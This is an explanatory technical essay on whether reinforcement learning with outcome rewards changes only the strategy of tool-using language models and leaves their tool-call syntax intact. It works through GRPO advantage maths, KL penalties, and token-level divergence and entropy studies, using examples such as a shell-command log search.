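# Does reinforcement learning change only the strategy of tool-using language models and leave their syntax intact?

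## What does the claim say, and where does it draw the line between syntax and strategy?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A tool-using model, or agent, also produces text that a program reads and carries out, such as a search query or shell command. The program returns the result as text, and the model continues from there. After the initial training on web-scale text, developers usually train such a model in two further stages. They first fine-tune it on example trajectories, which are written records of tasks done with tools. Then they apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks itself and is updated based on a score for each attempt. Many practitioners believe that fine-tuning determines how the model writes a tool call, and that reinforcement learning changes only its planning and efficiency.

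Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "how the model writes a tool call" covers.

### One trajectory, four layers

In *Basics of LLM Tool Use and the Road to Today's Agents*, a lecture from a course on training language models, Lambert describes tool use as a loop. The model emits a structured request with a tool name and arguments. A program called the orchestrator executes the request and appends the result to the model's context, and the model continues generating. The developer declares the available tools at the start of the context, usually in JSON, a standard notation for structured data.

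Suppose a user asks how many timeouts a web server logged yesterday, and the developer has declared one tool, `run_shell`, with one argument, `command`. The model writes a sentence of reasoning, emits a special token that marks the start of a tool call, and then writes:

```
{"name": "run_shell", "arguments": {"command": "grep -c timeout /var/log/server.log"}}
```

Another special token closes the call. The orchestrator runs the command, which counts the lines containing "timeout", and returns 0. The model could now report zero, but instead it makes another call to list the directory. The listing shows that the system compressed yesterday's log into a separate file overnight. The model searches that file with `zgrep -ci timeout /var/log/server.log.1.gz`, gets 41, and answers 41.

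| Layer | In the example | A typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tags and control tokens | The special tokens that open and close the call | The closing token never comes, so the orchestrator cannot tell where the call ends |
| Call structure and names | Braces, quotation marks and nesting; `run_shell` and `command` spelled as declared | A missing brace makes a malformed call, which no parser can read; `shell_run` makes a hallucinated call, which names a tool that does not exist |
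| Argument content | The search command, its flags, the file path | The call runs but searches the wrong file, or misses "Timeout" with a capital T |
| Strategy | Using a tool at all, looking in the directory after a zero, stopping at 41 | The model reports zero |

The top two layers are syntax. A parser with the list of declared tools can check them without knowing anything about the task. Strategy covers whether the model calls tools, which ones, when, how often and in what order, as well as when it checks its work or stops. People disagree about the argument content layer, because a wrong flag inside a well-formed call is neither a formatting error nor a planning decision.

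Two parts of a tool call involve both syntax and strategy. The token that opens the call is syntax, but emitting it instead of answering directly is a strategic decision to use a tool. The model also needs syntax to copy a declared tool name correctly, and strategy to choose which declared tool to call. Classifying tokens by position alone can therefore miscount a change in strategy as a change in syntax.

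The line also depends on how the tool is designed. In *Thinking with Programming Vision*, Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained models to inspect images by writing code, which replaces separate named tools for rotating, flipping or cropping with one general tool. One of their reasons was that with a fixed list of tools, even renaming one can force developers to retrain the model. When the tool is code, the outer call contains almost nothing, so nearly all possible errors are in the argument, such as a missing import, an invalid parameter or a crop in the wrong place. Readers may well take "syntax" here to mean valid Python, which is argument content in the table above.

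Lambert notes that production systems enforce valid JSON through constrained decoding, in which the software permits only tokens that keep the output valid. An agent running under constrained decoding will produce valid JSON whatever training has done to its weights, so its valid output is not evidence that training left its syntax intact.

### What each stage of training optimises

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the training procedure takes an example trajectory and raises the probability of each next token in it. Guo and colleagues write the loss as

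L_SFT(θ) = − Σ_t m_t log p_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here y_t is the token at position t, x the dialogue context, y_<t the model's own earlier tokens, and θ the model's weights. The mask m_t is 1 on the model's reasoning and tool calls. It is 0 on the user's words and the tool results, so the model does not learn to predict them. In the log example, every brace and quotation mark in the call has the same weight in the sum as the file path, and the tool's result, 0, is left out. The supervised checkpoint is the model at the end of this stage.

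Reinforcement learning starts from that checkpoint, but the model has no examples to copy. It makes several complete attempts at each task, called rollouts, which include its tool calls and their results. In the outcome-based form, a checker scores only the final result of each rollout, for instance by running a set of tests.

A widely used algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Older methods such as Proximal Policy Optimization train an extra network to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO compares the rollouts for a task with one another, as Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, explain. If a group of G rollouts earns rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

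A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

If two of eight rollouts on the log question end in the right answer, and the reward is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each successful rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failed one about −0.58. The update then makes the tokens of the successful rollouts more likely and those of the failed ones less likely, within a limit on how far the policy can usefully move in one update. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

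*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard set-up, in which every token the model writes in a rollout receives the same advantage, whether it is a closing brace or part of the decision to look in a directory.

### Pure outcome rewards and format rewards

By default, Yao and colleagues use a pure outcome reward, which is 1 if a rollout passes all tests and 0 otherwise. Their full recipe adds a small penalty for turns that nearly repeat an earlier one. Many other experiments add a format reward for output in the required form, regardless of the final result.

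The claim about syntax and strategy concerns training that rewards only outcomes. If the trainer rewards well-formed output and the output becomes better formed, that improvement doesn't show what rewarding outcomes does. A term labelled "outcome reward" may also reward syntax. The one Guo and colleagues use gives a point for the correct final answer and a point for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags. Two further terms reward using the tools that the task requires and penalize wasted turns. Because those terms act directly on strategy, this training run cannot show what rewarding outcomes alone would have changed.

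*MATCH* (2026) sorts rewards for tool use into three kinds. Some give a single yes-or-no score, some add up separate credit for the tool name, argument names and argument values, and some combine correctness with format and tool misuse. Even a yes-or-no reward need not be a pure outcome reward. If the call must parse and match a reference call to earn the point, the reward depends partly on syntax.

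### The claim as practitioners state it

Guo and colleagues' two-stage recipe is the plainest version of the claim. They start with SFT on about 5,000 trajectories generated with GPT-5 to teach "the fundamental syntax and patterns of tool use", then use reinforcement learning on about 40,000 items to "teach the model to strategize". The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) divides the field in much the same way. It assigns the "syntax and logic" of tool use to supervised learning, and strategic decisions, such as when to call a tool and when to rely on what the model already knows, to reinforcement learning.

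The idea goes back at least to *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), which found that reinforcement learning generalised better than SFT but still needed SFT beforehand to stabilise the output format. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same reasoning to design their training pipeline in *ACLArena*. They trained one 8-billion-parameter base model on four kinds of task in sequence. They went straight to reinforcement learning for mathematics and instruction following, but added a round of SFT first for web search and for an online-shop task with up to fifteen tools, because the base model lacked structured tool calls.

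None of this rules out reinforcement learning changing syntax, and some of the advice assumes that it can. The *Training* page in NVIDIA's developer documentation recommends SFT for the chat template and the tool-calling format so that reinforcement learning does not waste compute on learning them. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), on agents that use chemistry software, likewise describes reinforcement learning from an untrained start as slow, rather than unable, to acquire the tool-calling format.

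Yao and colleagues have published the most explicit statement that reinforcement learning preserves the skills underlying an agent's strategy. They study terminal agents, which type shell commands, and distinguish low-level skills (executing a single turn correctly) from high-level behaviours (patterns across turns, such as verifying a result before declaring the task done). They hypothesise that pre-training and SFT supply the skills, while reinforcement learning mainly shapes the behaviours that select and combine them, "largely preserving" the skills the agent already showed.

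To test the claim, the researchers listed 60 skills and had GPT-5.4 mark which of them appeared in the agent's record on each of 589 evaluation tasks, before and after reinforcement learning. Which skills tended to appear on the same tasks changed little, with a correlation of 0.83 between the before and after versions. Which tasks used similar sets of skills changed much more, with a correlation of only 0.27. The agent seemed to use much the same skills but distribute them differently across tasks.

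This is decent evidence for a claim somewhat different from the one about syntax. Yao and colleagues' examples of skills are composing a valid `grep` pipeline, running a test suite and installing a package, which would be mostly argument content in the log example. Their marks record only whether a skill appeared, so an agent that ran the test suite on its first try would receive the same mark as one that ran it after six malformed calls. The malformed-call rate could therefore change a lot without changing the 0.83.

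### SFT teaches strategy too

The recipe uses SFT to teach syntax, but SFT trains the model to imitate whole trajectories, including the decisions in them. Guo and colleagues deliberately included multi-tool sequences and recovery from errors in their SFT data. *One Policy Is Enough* credits its SFT warm-up with teaching the output format and a first approximation of correct tool selection. Lambert summarizes the purpose of SFT on tool trajectories as "formatting and tool selection".

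*MEMENTO* (2026) nearly reverses the usual view of what SFT and reinforcement learning each contribute. Its agents work through long material by compacting their context into notes and continuing from those. According to the paper, SFT gives the model the right strategy (when to write a note, what to record, how to resume), and reinforcement learning makes the execution reliable. After SFT the agent compacted too often, and reinforcement learning cut the excess within about 20 training steps. For one type of agent, the two stages together beat SFT alone by 23.9 points of accuracy and reinforcement learning alone by 8.8. This is compatible with the claim that reinforcement learning leaves syntax intact, but it counts against the simpler view that SFT teaches only syntax and reinforcement learning only strategy.

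Not all models need both SFT and reinforcement learning. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) compared SFT, reinforcement learning and the two in sequence on six sizes of the Qwen3 model, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. With equal amounts of data, the combination brought no consistent benefit. However, the runs that used only reinforcement learning started from instruction-tuned models, so they provide little evidence about a base model that has never written a tool call. Yao and colleagues similarly report that weaker base models need the SFT stage, while stronger ones with broad skills can skip it.

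### Three readings, and what would refute them

The claim matters for predicting an agent's behaviour. If syntax carries over from the supervised checkpoint, tests of the checkpoint's calls and the filters that parse them still apply after reinforcement learning. Strategy can't be assumed to carry over in the same way. In *PRIOR* (2026), one reinforcement-learning recipe was applied to three supervised checkpoints, and the tool initiation rate (the share of rollouts with at least one tool call) rose in one, declined in another and collapsed in the third.

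On the strict reading, syntax never changes under a pure outcome reward. A single run with no format reward and no constrained decoding would refute this if the rate of malformed or hallucinated calls rose or fell by more than sampling noise. A fall counts because an improvement in syntax is still a change.

The comparative reading is that syntax changes less than strategy. This is closest to the wording of Yao and colleagues, who use "primarily" and "largely". A training run in which syntax changed at least as much as strategy would refute it, but only if both changes were measured on a common scale. Suppose malformed calls drop from 4% to 1% while the average number of calls per task drops from six to five. The first is a fall of three percentage points, or three quarters, and the second is a fall of one call, or one sixth. Comparing the model's token probabilities before and after training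 measures both layers in the same unit, though the opening token and the tool name still have to be classified as syntax or strategy. A checkpoint that already writes 99.9% of its calls correctly also has almost no room to improve, so its stability may be due more to this floor effect than to the nature of reinforcement learning.

Under the conditional reading, syntax stays fixed only where SFT had already made it reliable. Elsewhere, reinforcement learning may improve or damage it. The strongest evidence against this reading would be a checkpoint whose reliable calls break down under a pure outcome reward. Weaker evidence would be a checkpoint whose calls remain just as unreliable while its success rate rises.

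Two papers' results fit the conditional reading less well than they first appear to. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) applied GRPO to search agents without any SFT, and late in training the models stopped searching and guessed the answer in a single turn. The paper attributes this to the lack of an SFT phase to anchor the tool-calling syntax. *MEMENTO* likewise found that without SFT, reinforcement learning taught its agent to avoid the tool. But both papers observed a fall in tool use, which is a change of strategy. Bad syntax may well have caused it, since an agent has little reason to make calls that rarely work. The malformed-call rate can't show whether it did, because an agent that stops calling the tool also stops producing malformed calls.

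The conditional reading also needs a definition of "reliable" fixed before the run. Otherwise its defenders can explain away any breakdown by saying the checkpoint wasn't reliable enough. The right threshold depends on how many calls the task takes. If 99% of calls parse and errors are independent, a two-call search has no malformed calls 98% of the time, while a fifty-call terminal session has none about 61% of the time.

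## Why would rewarding outcomes leave syntax alone?

GRPO usually changes syntax less than strategy, even though it gives a closing brace the same advantage as a strategic decision in the same rollout. Closing braces appear in both successful and failed rollouts, so their positive and negative advantages cancel.

### What all rollouts share cancels out

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) calculates how strongly GRPO reinforces or suppresses a feature of a rollout. A feature is anything a rollout either has or lacks, such as "every call is valid JSON" or "the agent read the file before editing it".

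Take a group of G rollouts of which n succeed, with reward 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is n/G and the standard deviation is √(n(G−n))/G. With these values, the advantage formula gives each successful rollout

A⁺ = √((G−n)/n)

and each failed rollout

A⁻ = −√(n/(G−n))

Suppose k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures have the feature. The advantages of those rollouts add up to

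A⁺k⁺ + A⁻k⁻ = √(n(G−n)) · (k⁺/n − k⁻/(G−n))

The square root is positive whenever the group contains both successes and failures, so the sign depends on the bracket, which is the share of successes with the feature minus the share of failures with it. The derivation ignores clipping (GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability can usefully move in one update), any penalty for drifting from the starting model, and constants that vary by token. It is therefore a better guide to the direction of the push than to how far the model will move.

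Suppose an agent makes eight attempts to fix a bug and four pass the tests. The square root is then 4, and the advantage is +1 for each passing attempt and −1 for each failing one.

| Feature | Successes with it | Failures with it | Push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The JSON in every call is valid | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 × (1 − 1) = 0 |
| The agent reads the file before editing it | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 × (3/4 − 1/4) = +2 |
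| A call lacks its closing tag | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 × (0 − 2/4) = −2 |

Valid JSON gets no push because it doesn't distinguish the successful rollouts from the failed ones. A clumsy search command would also get a push of 0 if all eight rollouts used it. Abdulsalam and colleagues note that, over many rollouts, the push tracks the covariance between a feature and the reward. That covariance is zero for a feature that never varies. A good supervised checkpoint uses almost the same syntax for every call but varies a lot in what it does with its calls. This is the main reason to expect outcome rewards to change strategy and leave syntax alone.

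The missing tag, however, gets as large a push as reading the file first, because the formula doesn't treat syntax specially. Outcome rewards therefore do penalize syntax errors that make the agent fail the task, but few groups contain such errors. If one rollout in a hundred contains a malformed call, only about 8% of groups of eight will contain any.

The penalty also depends on how hard the task is. A malformed rollout that is the only failure among eight gets an advantage of −2.65. If seven of the eight fail, each failure gets only −0.38. So GRPO should suppress syntax errors most strongly on tasks the agent has nearly mastered.

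### Accidental features get credit too

GRPO does not isolate which feature of a rollout caused the success. Suppose two of the eight rollouts put an extra space after every colon in their JSON, which doesn't affect parsing. If both succeed, the extra space gets a push of +2, the same as reading the file first. With four successes in eight, this happens by chance about 21% of the time. The chance that both fail is the same, so the effect averages out over many groups.

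The effect of training on a quirk such as an added space doesn't average out if the quirk tends to accompany something useful. For example, if the model adds the space mostly in rollouts where it also plans carefully, training consistently reinforces the space even though it contributes nothing. This wouldn't raise the rate of malformed calls during training, but calls could fail if the developer later runs the agent with a stricter parser.

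GRPO is less prone to this than rejection fine-tuning, which samples rollouts, keeps the successful ones and trains on them as in SFT. Rejection fine-tuning has no counterpart to the k⁻ term, so it reinforces a useless step in a successful rollout even if that step is more common in failed ones. Abdulsalam and colleagues observed this difference on a synthetic symbol-rewriting task, though their reward also required parseable output, so it didn't depend only on the outcome.

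### A near-certain token barely moves

Even where credit and blame don't cancel, the update to a token depends on how likely the token already was. At each position the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_i exp(z_i)

If the model samples a token with probability p, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to its own logit is

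∂ log p / ∂z = 1 − p

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* bases its analysis of GRPO on the factor 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This factor is 0.001 for a closing tag at p = 0.999 and 0.5 for a choice at p = 0.5, which is 500 times as large. In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) proved that, under mild assumptions about the layers, the size of a single token's gradient at any layer lies between two bounds proportional to 1 − p.

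To see how this changes the probabilities, suppose only two tokens are possible at a position, and the trainer takes one gradient step on their logits. The step size is 1, which is far larger than in practice.

| Sampled token | Probability before | Advantage | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The choice to look in the directory | 0.5 | +1 | 0.73 |
| The correct closing tag | 0.999 | +1 | 0.999002 |
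| A malformed alternative to the tag | 0.001 | −1 | 0.00014 |
| A malformed alternative to the tag | 0.001 | +1 | 0.0073 |

The last two rows show the reverse case, where the model does sample a rare token and the token gets close to the largest possible update, up or down depending on the rollout's score. A malformed token's probability drops by a factor of seven if it makes the rollout fail, but the error becomes seven times as likely if the agent recovers from the broken call and solves the task.

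Such samples are rare. In the two-token case, the average update to the tag's logit is p(1 − p) times the difference between the average advantage of rollouts with the tag and that of rollouts with the alternative. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for the even choice and about 0.001 for the tag, so the strategic choice still changes far more on average. But the one-in-a-thousand samples of the malformed token carry as much weight in that average as all the samples of the correct tag. Reliable syntax should therefore change very little in most updates, with an occasional large change.

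Clipping limits some of these sudden changes. GRPO divides a token's current probability by its probability when the model sampled it. Once this ratio has moved too far in the direction of the advantage, the token stops contributing to the update. Clipping matters when the trainer reuses the same rollouts for several steps. It can't limit the first step on a fresh rollout, because the ratio is then exactly 1.

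*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) found that the ratio varies most for rare tokens, so clipping removes those first. In its comparison, rare tokens can dominate the gradient when training uses two updates per rollout, but with sixteen, clipping removes many of them and common tokens dominate. The number of updates per rollout, a general training setting, therefore partly determines how much a stray malformed call changes the model.

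A bigger problem with the argument from 1 − p is that the trainer can't adjust each token's logits separately. All the logits depend on the same weights, so an update meant for one token also moves others. Yang and colleagues measured this while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on logic puzzles. When they updated the model only on tokens with a probability below 0.25, the tokens above 0.75 shifted more than when they updated the model on those tokens directly. In an ordinary update, slightly under half of the tokens above 0.75 with a positive advantage became more likely, although the update should have raised all of them.

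So a closing tag's probability can still change even when its own update is small. A tag with probability 0.999 is somewhat protected, since a given change in its logit alters its probability very little. But side effects from updates to other tokens could add up over thousands of updates, and the reward doesn't correct them until calls begin to fail.

### Training on the model's own output keeps it close to the start

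SFT can make a model more likely to write any text that a developer puts in the training set. Reinforcement learning works on-policy, meaning it trains on the model's own current output and can only make that output more or less likely.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that on-policy training therefore favours, among all the policies that solve a task, those closest to the starting one. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a starting policy π₀ and a trained policy π it is

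KL(π₀ ‖ π) = E_{y∼π₀}[log π₀(y) − log π(y)]

which is zero if the two are identical and grows as π makes the starting policy's typical outputs less likely.

Suppose we sample rollouts from the original policy, π₀, and discard the failures. The remaining distribution always succeeds, and the paper proves that no other always-successful distribution q has a smaller divergence KL(q ‖ π₀). Discarding failures doesn't change the relative odds of the successes, so if π₀ puts a space after the colon in 90% of its successful rollouts, the new distribution does so in 90% of all rollouts. Malformed calls that always cause failure disappear.

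Shenfeld and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with a binary reward converges to the closest successful policy. They acknowledge that neural networks don't generally meet those conditions, so the finding explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee that training will end there.

Their experiments support the tendency. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. On each task they compared SFT with reinforcement learning that used a binary reward and no explicit KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings, then compared how much earlier ability each method lost at a given level of success on the new task. They measured the language model's earlier ability on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge and programming.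 As the new skill improved, the earlier scores hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT.

The KL divergence on the new task predicted how much a model forgot, regardless of the training method. A quadratic fit explained 71% of the variance in forgetting for the language models and 96% in a small image-classification experiment. In that experiment, the researchers could also compute the ideal SFT labels, which solve the task while staying closest to the starting model. Training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In a comparison of four training objectives on the chemistry task, the two on-policy ones reached the same accuracy as the others with a much smaller KL divergence, even though one of them used only successes. The model's internal representations of unrelated text also stayed closer to the original after reinforcement learning,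 with a similarity of 0.94, compared with 0.56 after SFT.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning changes a model less than SFT does, but it is only indirect evidence about syntax, because none of the benchmarks counts malformed calls. The tool-use evaluation extracted calls with a text pattern and compared them with reference calls, so its score depended partly on syntax.

An agent can also stay close to its checkpoint in KL divergence and still write many more broken calls. If the probability of a closing tag drops from 0.999 to 0.9, one call in ten breaks, but the divergence at that position is only about 0.10. Raising the probability of a strategic choice from 0.5 to 0.9 gives a larger divergence, about 0.51.

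Later work also disputes how general the tendency is and what causes it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on five visual reasoning tasks in succession. Its average on eleven outside benchmarks fell from 59.5 to 53.1 with GRPO and to 44.9 with SFT. The 6.4-point drop with reinforcement learning was less than half the drop with SFT, but it was not negligible.

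On-policy data may not be the reason either. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) studied distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's token probabilities. At equal learning rates, training on the student's own output caused slightly more forgetting than off-policy training in nearly every comparison, and the learning rate affected forgetting more than the source of the data did.

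*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with a form of self-distillation that is also on-policy, in which the model learns to match, token by token, a version of itself that has seen extra information such as a solution. After training on four domains in sequence, one self-distilled model's tool-use score had fallen from 48.90% to 9.93%. GRPO ended above the original model in every category. This suggests that GRPO stays close to the original model partly because it rewards whole rollouts rather than prescribing individual tokens. If so, its reward would not favor one way of writing a call over another when both work.

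### An explicit penalty for drifting

Developers can also enforce closeness directly, by subtracting a KL penalty from the reward:

J(π) = E_{y∼π}[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is a frozen reference model, usually the checkpoint from which reinforcement learning started, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of the same course, derives the policy that maximizes this objective:

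π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

With a binary reward, this multiplies the probability of every successful rollout by the same factor, exp(1/β), and then rescales. Two successful rollouts therefore keep their relative odds, even if their calls are formatted differently. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if β is 0, the objective contains no reference to the starting model. Any closeness to that model then has to come from the training process.

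Several recent tool-using agents are trained without a KL penalty. Lambert reports that the recipes for the GLM-5 and Kimi K3 models have none. In tests of TMax, a recipe for terminal agents, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the recipe sets the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.

The reward and the KL penalty protect only what the model writes during training. Luo and colleagues point out that GRPO computes the KL term on prompts from the current task, whereas forgetting concerns earlier tasks. In their experiments, the penalty consistently reduced learning on new tasks but did not consistently improve final accuracy across all the tasks. An agent trained only on web search may never write a shell command during training, so if the updates damaged its format for shell commands, neither the reward nor the penalty would reflect the damage.

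### Unreliable syntax gets no such protection

All three arguments depend on the checkpoint already writing its calls correctly almost every time. If it doesn't, the same mathematics predicts that syntax will change. Suppose only three of eight rollouts succeed, and four of the five failures contain a malformed call. The push on malformed calls is √15 × (0 − 4/5), or about −3.1. If the agent read the file first in two of the successes and two of the failures, the push on that habit is about +1.0. In this example, a pure outcome reward pushes on syntax three times as hard as on strategy. A token that the model gets right only half the time also has a large 1 − p, so its probability changes easily.

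If the checkpoint's syntax is so poor that every rollout fails, outcome rewards can't improve it until an occasional rollout succeeds.

Rewarding outcomes may not remove errors that the agent can easily recover from. Many orchestrators return an error message after a malformed call, and the agent tries again. If half the successes and half the failures contain such a call, the push on it is zero, just as it is for valid JSON that appears in every rollout. An agent could therefore keep writing one malformed call in ten throughout reinforcement learning while its success rate climbs, unless retries use up a limited number of turns or otherwise reduce the chance of success.

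## Which tokens does reinforcement learning change?

To see which tokens change, researchers run the same text through the model before and after reinforcement learning and compare the two versions' next-token probabilities at each position. Because both versions read the same preceding text, the comparison shows how training changed each choice of token, but not how it changed the situations in which the model has to choose. The most detailed measurements come from mathematics, where the model writes a solution without calling tools.

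### Most positions barely change

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained with reinforcement learning. One version, SimpleRL, used GRPO, and the other used DAPO, a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty and a looser limit on how far an update can raise a token's probability. The comparison used solutions each trained model had written to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

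They measured the difference at each position with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two next-token distributions and M is their average, it is

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

This is zero if the distributions are identical and at most log 2, about 0.69, if they have no token in common.

The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions with DAPO and more than 98% with SimpleRL. The same sparse pattern appeared in other models (Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B) and on a set of graduate-level science questions. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 32-billion-parameter base model shifted many more positions, so the sparsity isn't a general property of fine-tuning.

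Numerals, operators and other structural parts of mathematical expressions dominated the stable positions. Function words, words that steer the reasoning and some fragments of equations were common where the distributions differed. But the type of token alone doesn't reliably predict a shift. "The" was among the most frequent words at shifted positions, yet the distribution hardly changed at most occurrences of "the".

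Reinforcement learning also changed formatting. The average divergence was highest at the start of a solution and fell in the middle. It rose modestly again near the end, which Meng and colleagues link to changes in how the model formats its answer and when it stops. DAPO also changed some predictions that the base model had been confident about, while SimpleRL mostly changed uncertain ones.

### Swapping a few tokens restores or erases the gains

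Most of the improvement in accuracy came from this small share of positions. To test this, Meng and colleagues let the base model write a solution but used the trained model's next token wherever the two models' distributions differed by more than a set threshold. They also did the reverse, inserting the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions.

| Competition | Trained version | Tokens inserted from | Tokens changed per solution | Accuracy |
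| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Trained model | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% → above 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base model | 29 (5%) | 25.5% → below 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Trained model | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% → above 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% → below 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Trained model | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% → above 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base model | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% → below 4% |
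| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Trained model | 230 (6.5%) | 5% → above 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Base model | 181 (9.9%) | 32% → below 4.5% |

The counts leave out swaps in which both models picked the same token anyway.

The informative result is how few tokens had to be swapped to recover the gains. The recovery itself is expected, because a procedure that follows the trained model wherever the two models noticeably disagree is nearly the trained model, and the paper proves a bound to that effect. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps increased, so the gains didn't depend on one decisive token. Many of the inserted base-model tokens looked reasonable to a human reader but still made the solution go wrong.

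Even at the shifted positions, reinforcement learning mostly reordered tokens that the base model already favoured. The trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time with DAPO and more than 90% with SimpleRL. About 5% of these first choices with DAPO, and almost none with SimpleRL, had a probability below 0.01 in the base model.

These figures could miss serious damage to syntax, even though they fit the view that reinforcement learning changes decisions and leaves routine text alone. Before computing the divergence, Meng and colleagues kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 70% of the probability, to match how they sampled solutions. In the earlier example of a closing tag whose probability falls from 0.999 to 0.9, this cut-off leaves only the tag in both models' distributions, so the divergence is exactly zero. Zero is a fair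 measure for an agent that samples with the same cut-off, since it would never write the malformed alternative, but an agent that samples from the full distribution would break one call in ten.

The researchers repeated the analysis with estimates of the full distributions and found the same sparsity. Even then, the closing tag's divergence would be 0.033, well below the 0.1 they use to mark a large shift.

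### The change follows the model's uncertainty

Token entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. If p(v) is the probability of token v, the entropy is

H = − Σ_v p(v) log p(v)

This is zero when the model is certain and 0.69 for an even choice between two tokens.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) tested how closely changes in tokens' log-probabilities follow their entropy. Qwen3-14B continued 32 mathematics prompts for 64 tokens each, always choosing the most likely token. Verma computed the log-probabilities of these 2,048 tokens under the original model and under a checkpoint after 200 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics. The rank correlation between a token's entropy in the original model and the size of the change in its log-probability was 0.95. The 10% of tokens with the highest entropy accounted for 70.3% of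 the total change, and the half with the highest entropy accounted for 99.8%.

Part of this correlation is arithmetic. A token with probability 0.999 can gain at most 0.001 in log-probability, whereas one with probability 0.5 can gain 0.69. But a confident token can still lose probability. A fall from 0.999 to 0.9 would count as a change of 0.10, and the lower half accounts for only 0.2% of the total change, so very few of its tokens can have fallen that far. The result is therefore evidence that confident tokens changed little, as the small size of their updates would suggest.

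Verma's result doesn't contradict the finding that DAPO overrode some confident predictions. Verma followed the original model's text, so the comparison excluded passages that only the trained model would write. It also covered only the first 64 tokens of each response, and the two studies used different training runs. Verma cautions that the result is a correlation and that it covers mathematics, not multi-turn tool trajectories.

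### Agents are certain how a command starts and less certain how it continues

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, measured entropy inside the commands of terminal agents. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on the same 50,000 trajectories. One copy learned to predict only the agent's own tokens, as is standard. The other also learned to predict the tool results, because the mask m_t in its SFT loss was set to 1 on those tokens too. They then gave both copies the same GRPO training with a pass-or-fail reward.

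The researchers took 200 of each agent's attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 terminal tasks, and averaged the entropy at each position in a command. After reinforcement learning, the two agents had about the same entropy over the first few tokens. Entropy remained higher in the later arguments, flags and paths for the agent that had learned to predict tool results.

These agents write their commands as text inside a JSON object, so the whole command is argument content, including the program name at the start. The measurement therefore shows variation within the disputed layer between syntax and strategy, but not how certain the agents were of the surrounding JSON.

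The two agents also had different supervised training, so the difference between them isn't a change that reinforcement learning caused. For the 8-billion-parameter agents, Zhang and colleagues also give averages from before and after reinforcement learning.

| Agent | Stage | Entropy, all agent tokens | Entropy, command tokens | Lead of top command token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard SFT | Before | 0.683 | 0.308 | 7.00 |
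| Standard SFT | After | 0.716 | 0.312 | 7.55 |
| SFT with tool results | Before | 0.706 | 0.321 | 6.56 |
| SFT with tool results | After | 0.779 | 0.320 | 7.24 |

The last column is the average margin between the most likely token and the runner-up, apparently in logits. Command entropy hardly changed, though the agents became less certain overall. Either they became less certain about their other text, mainly reasoning, or commands made up a smaller share of what they wrote. The wider margin may mean that reinforcement learning made the agents even more certain of command tokens that were already near-certain. Such tokens contribute almost nothing to entropy, so this change would barely affect average entropy.

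An agent can be just as certain of a new command as it was of the old one, so stable entropy doesn't mean that the commands stayed the same. The standard agent repeated an exact command 45.7 times per trajectory on average before reinforcement learning, and once afterwards. The share of errors after which it reissued the same command fell from 55.5% to 0.7%. Unlike average entropy, a comparison of token probabilities before and after training could have located this change.

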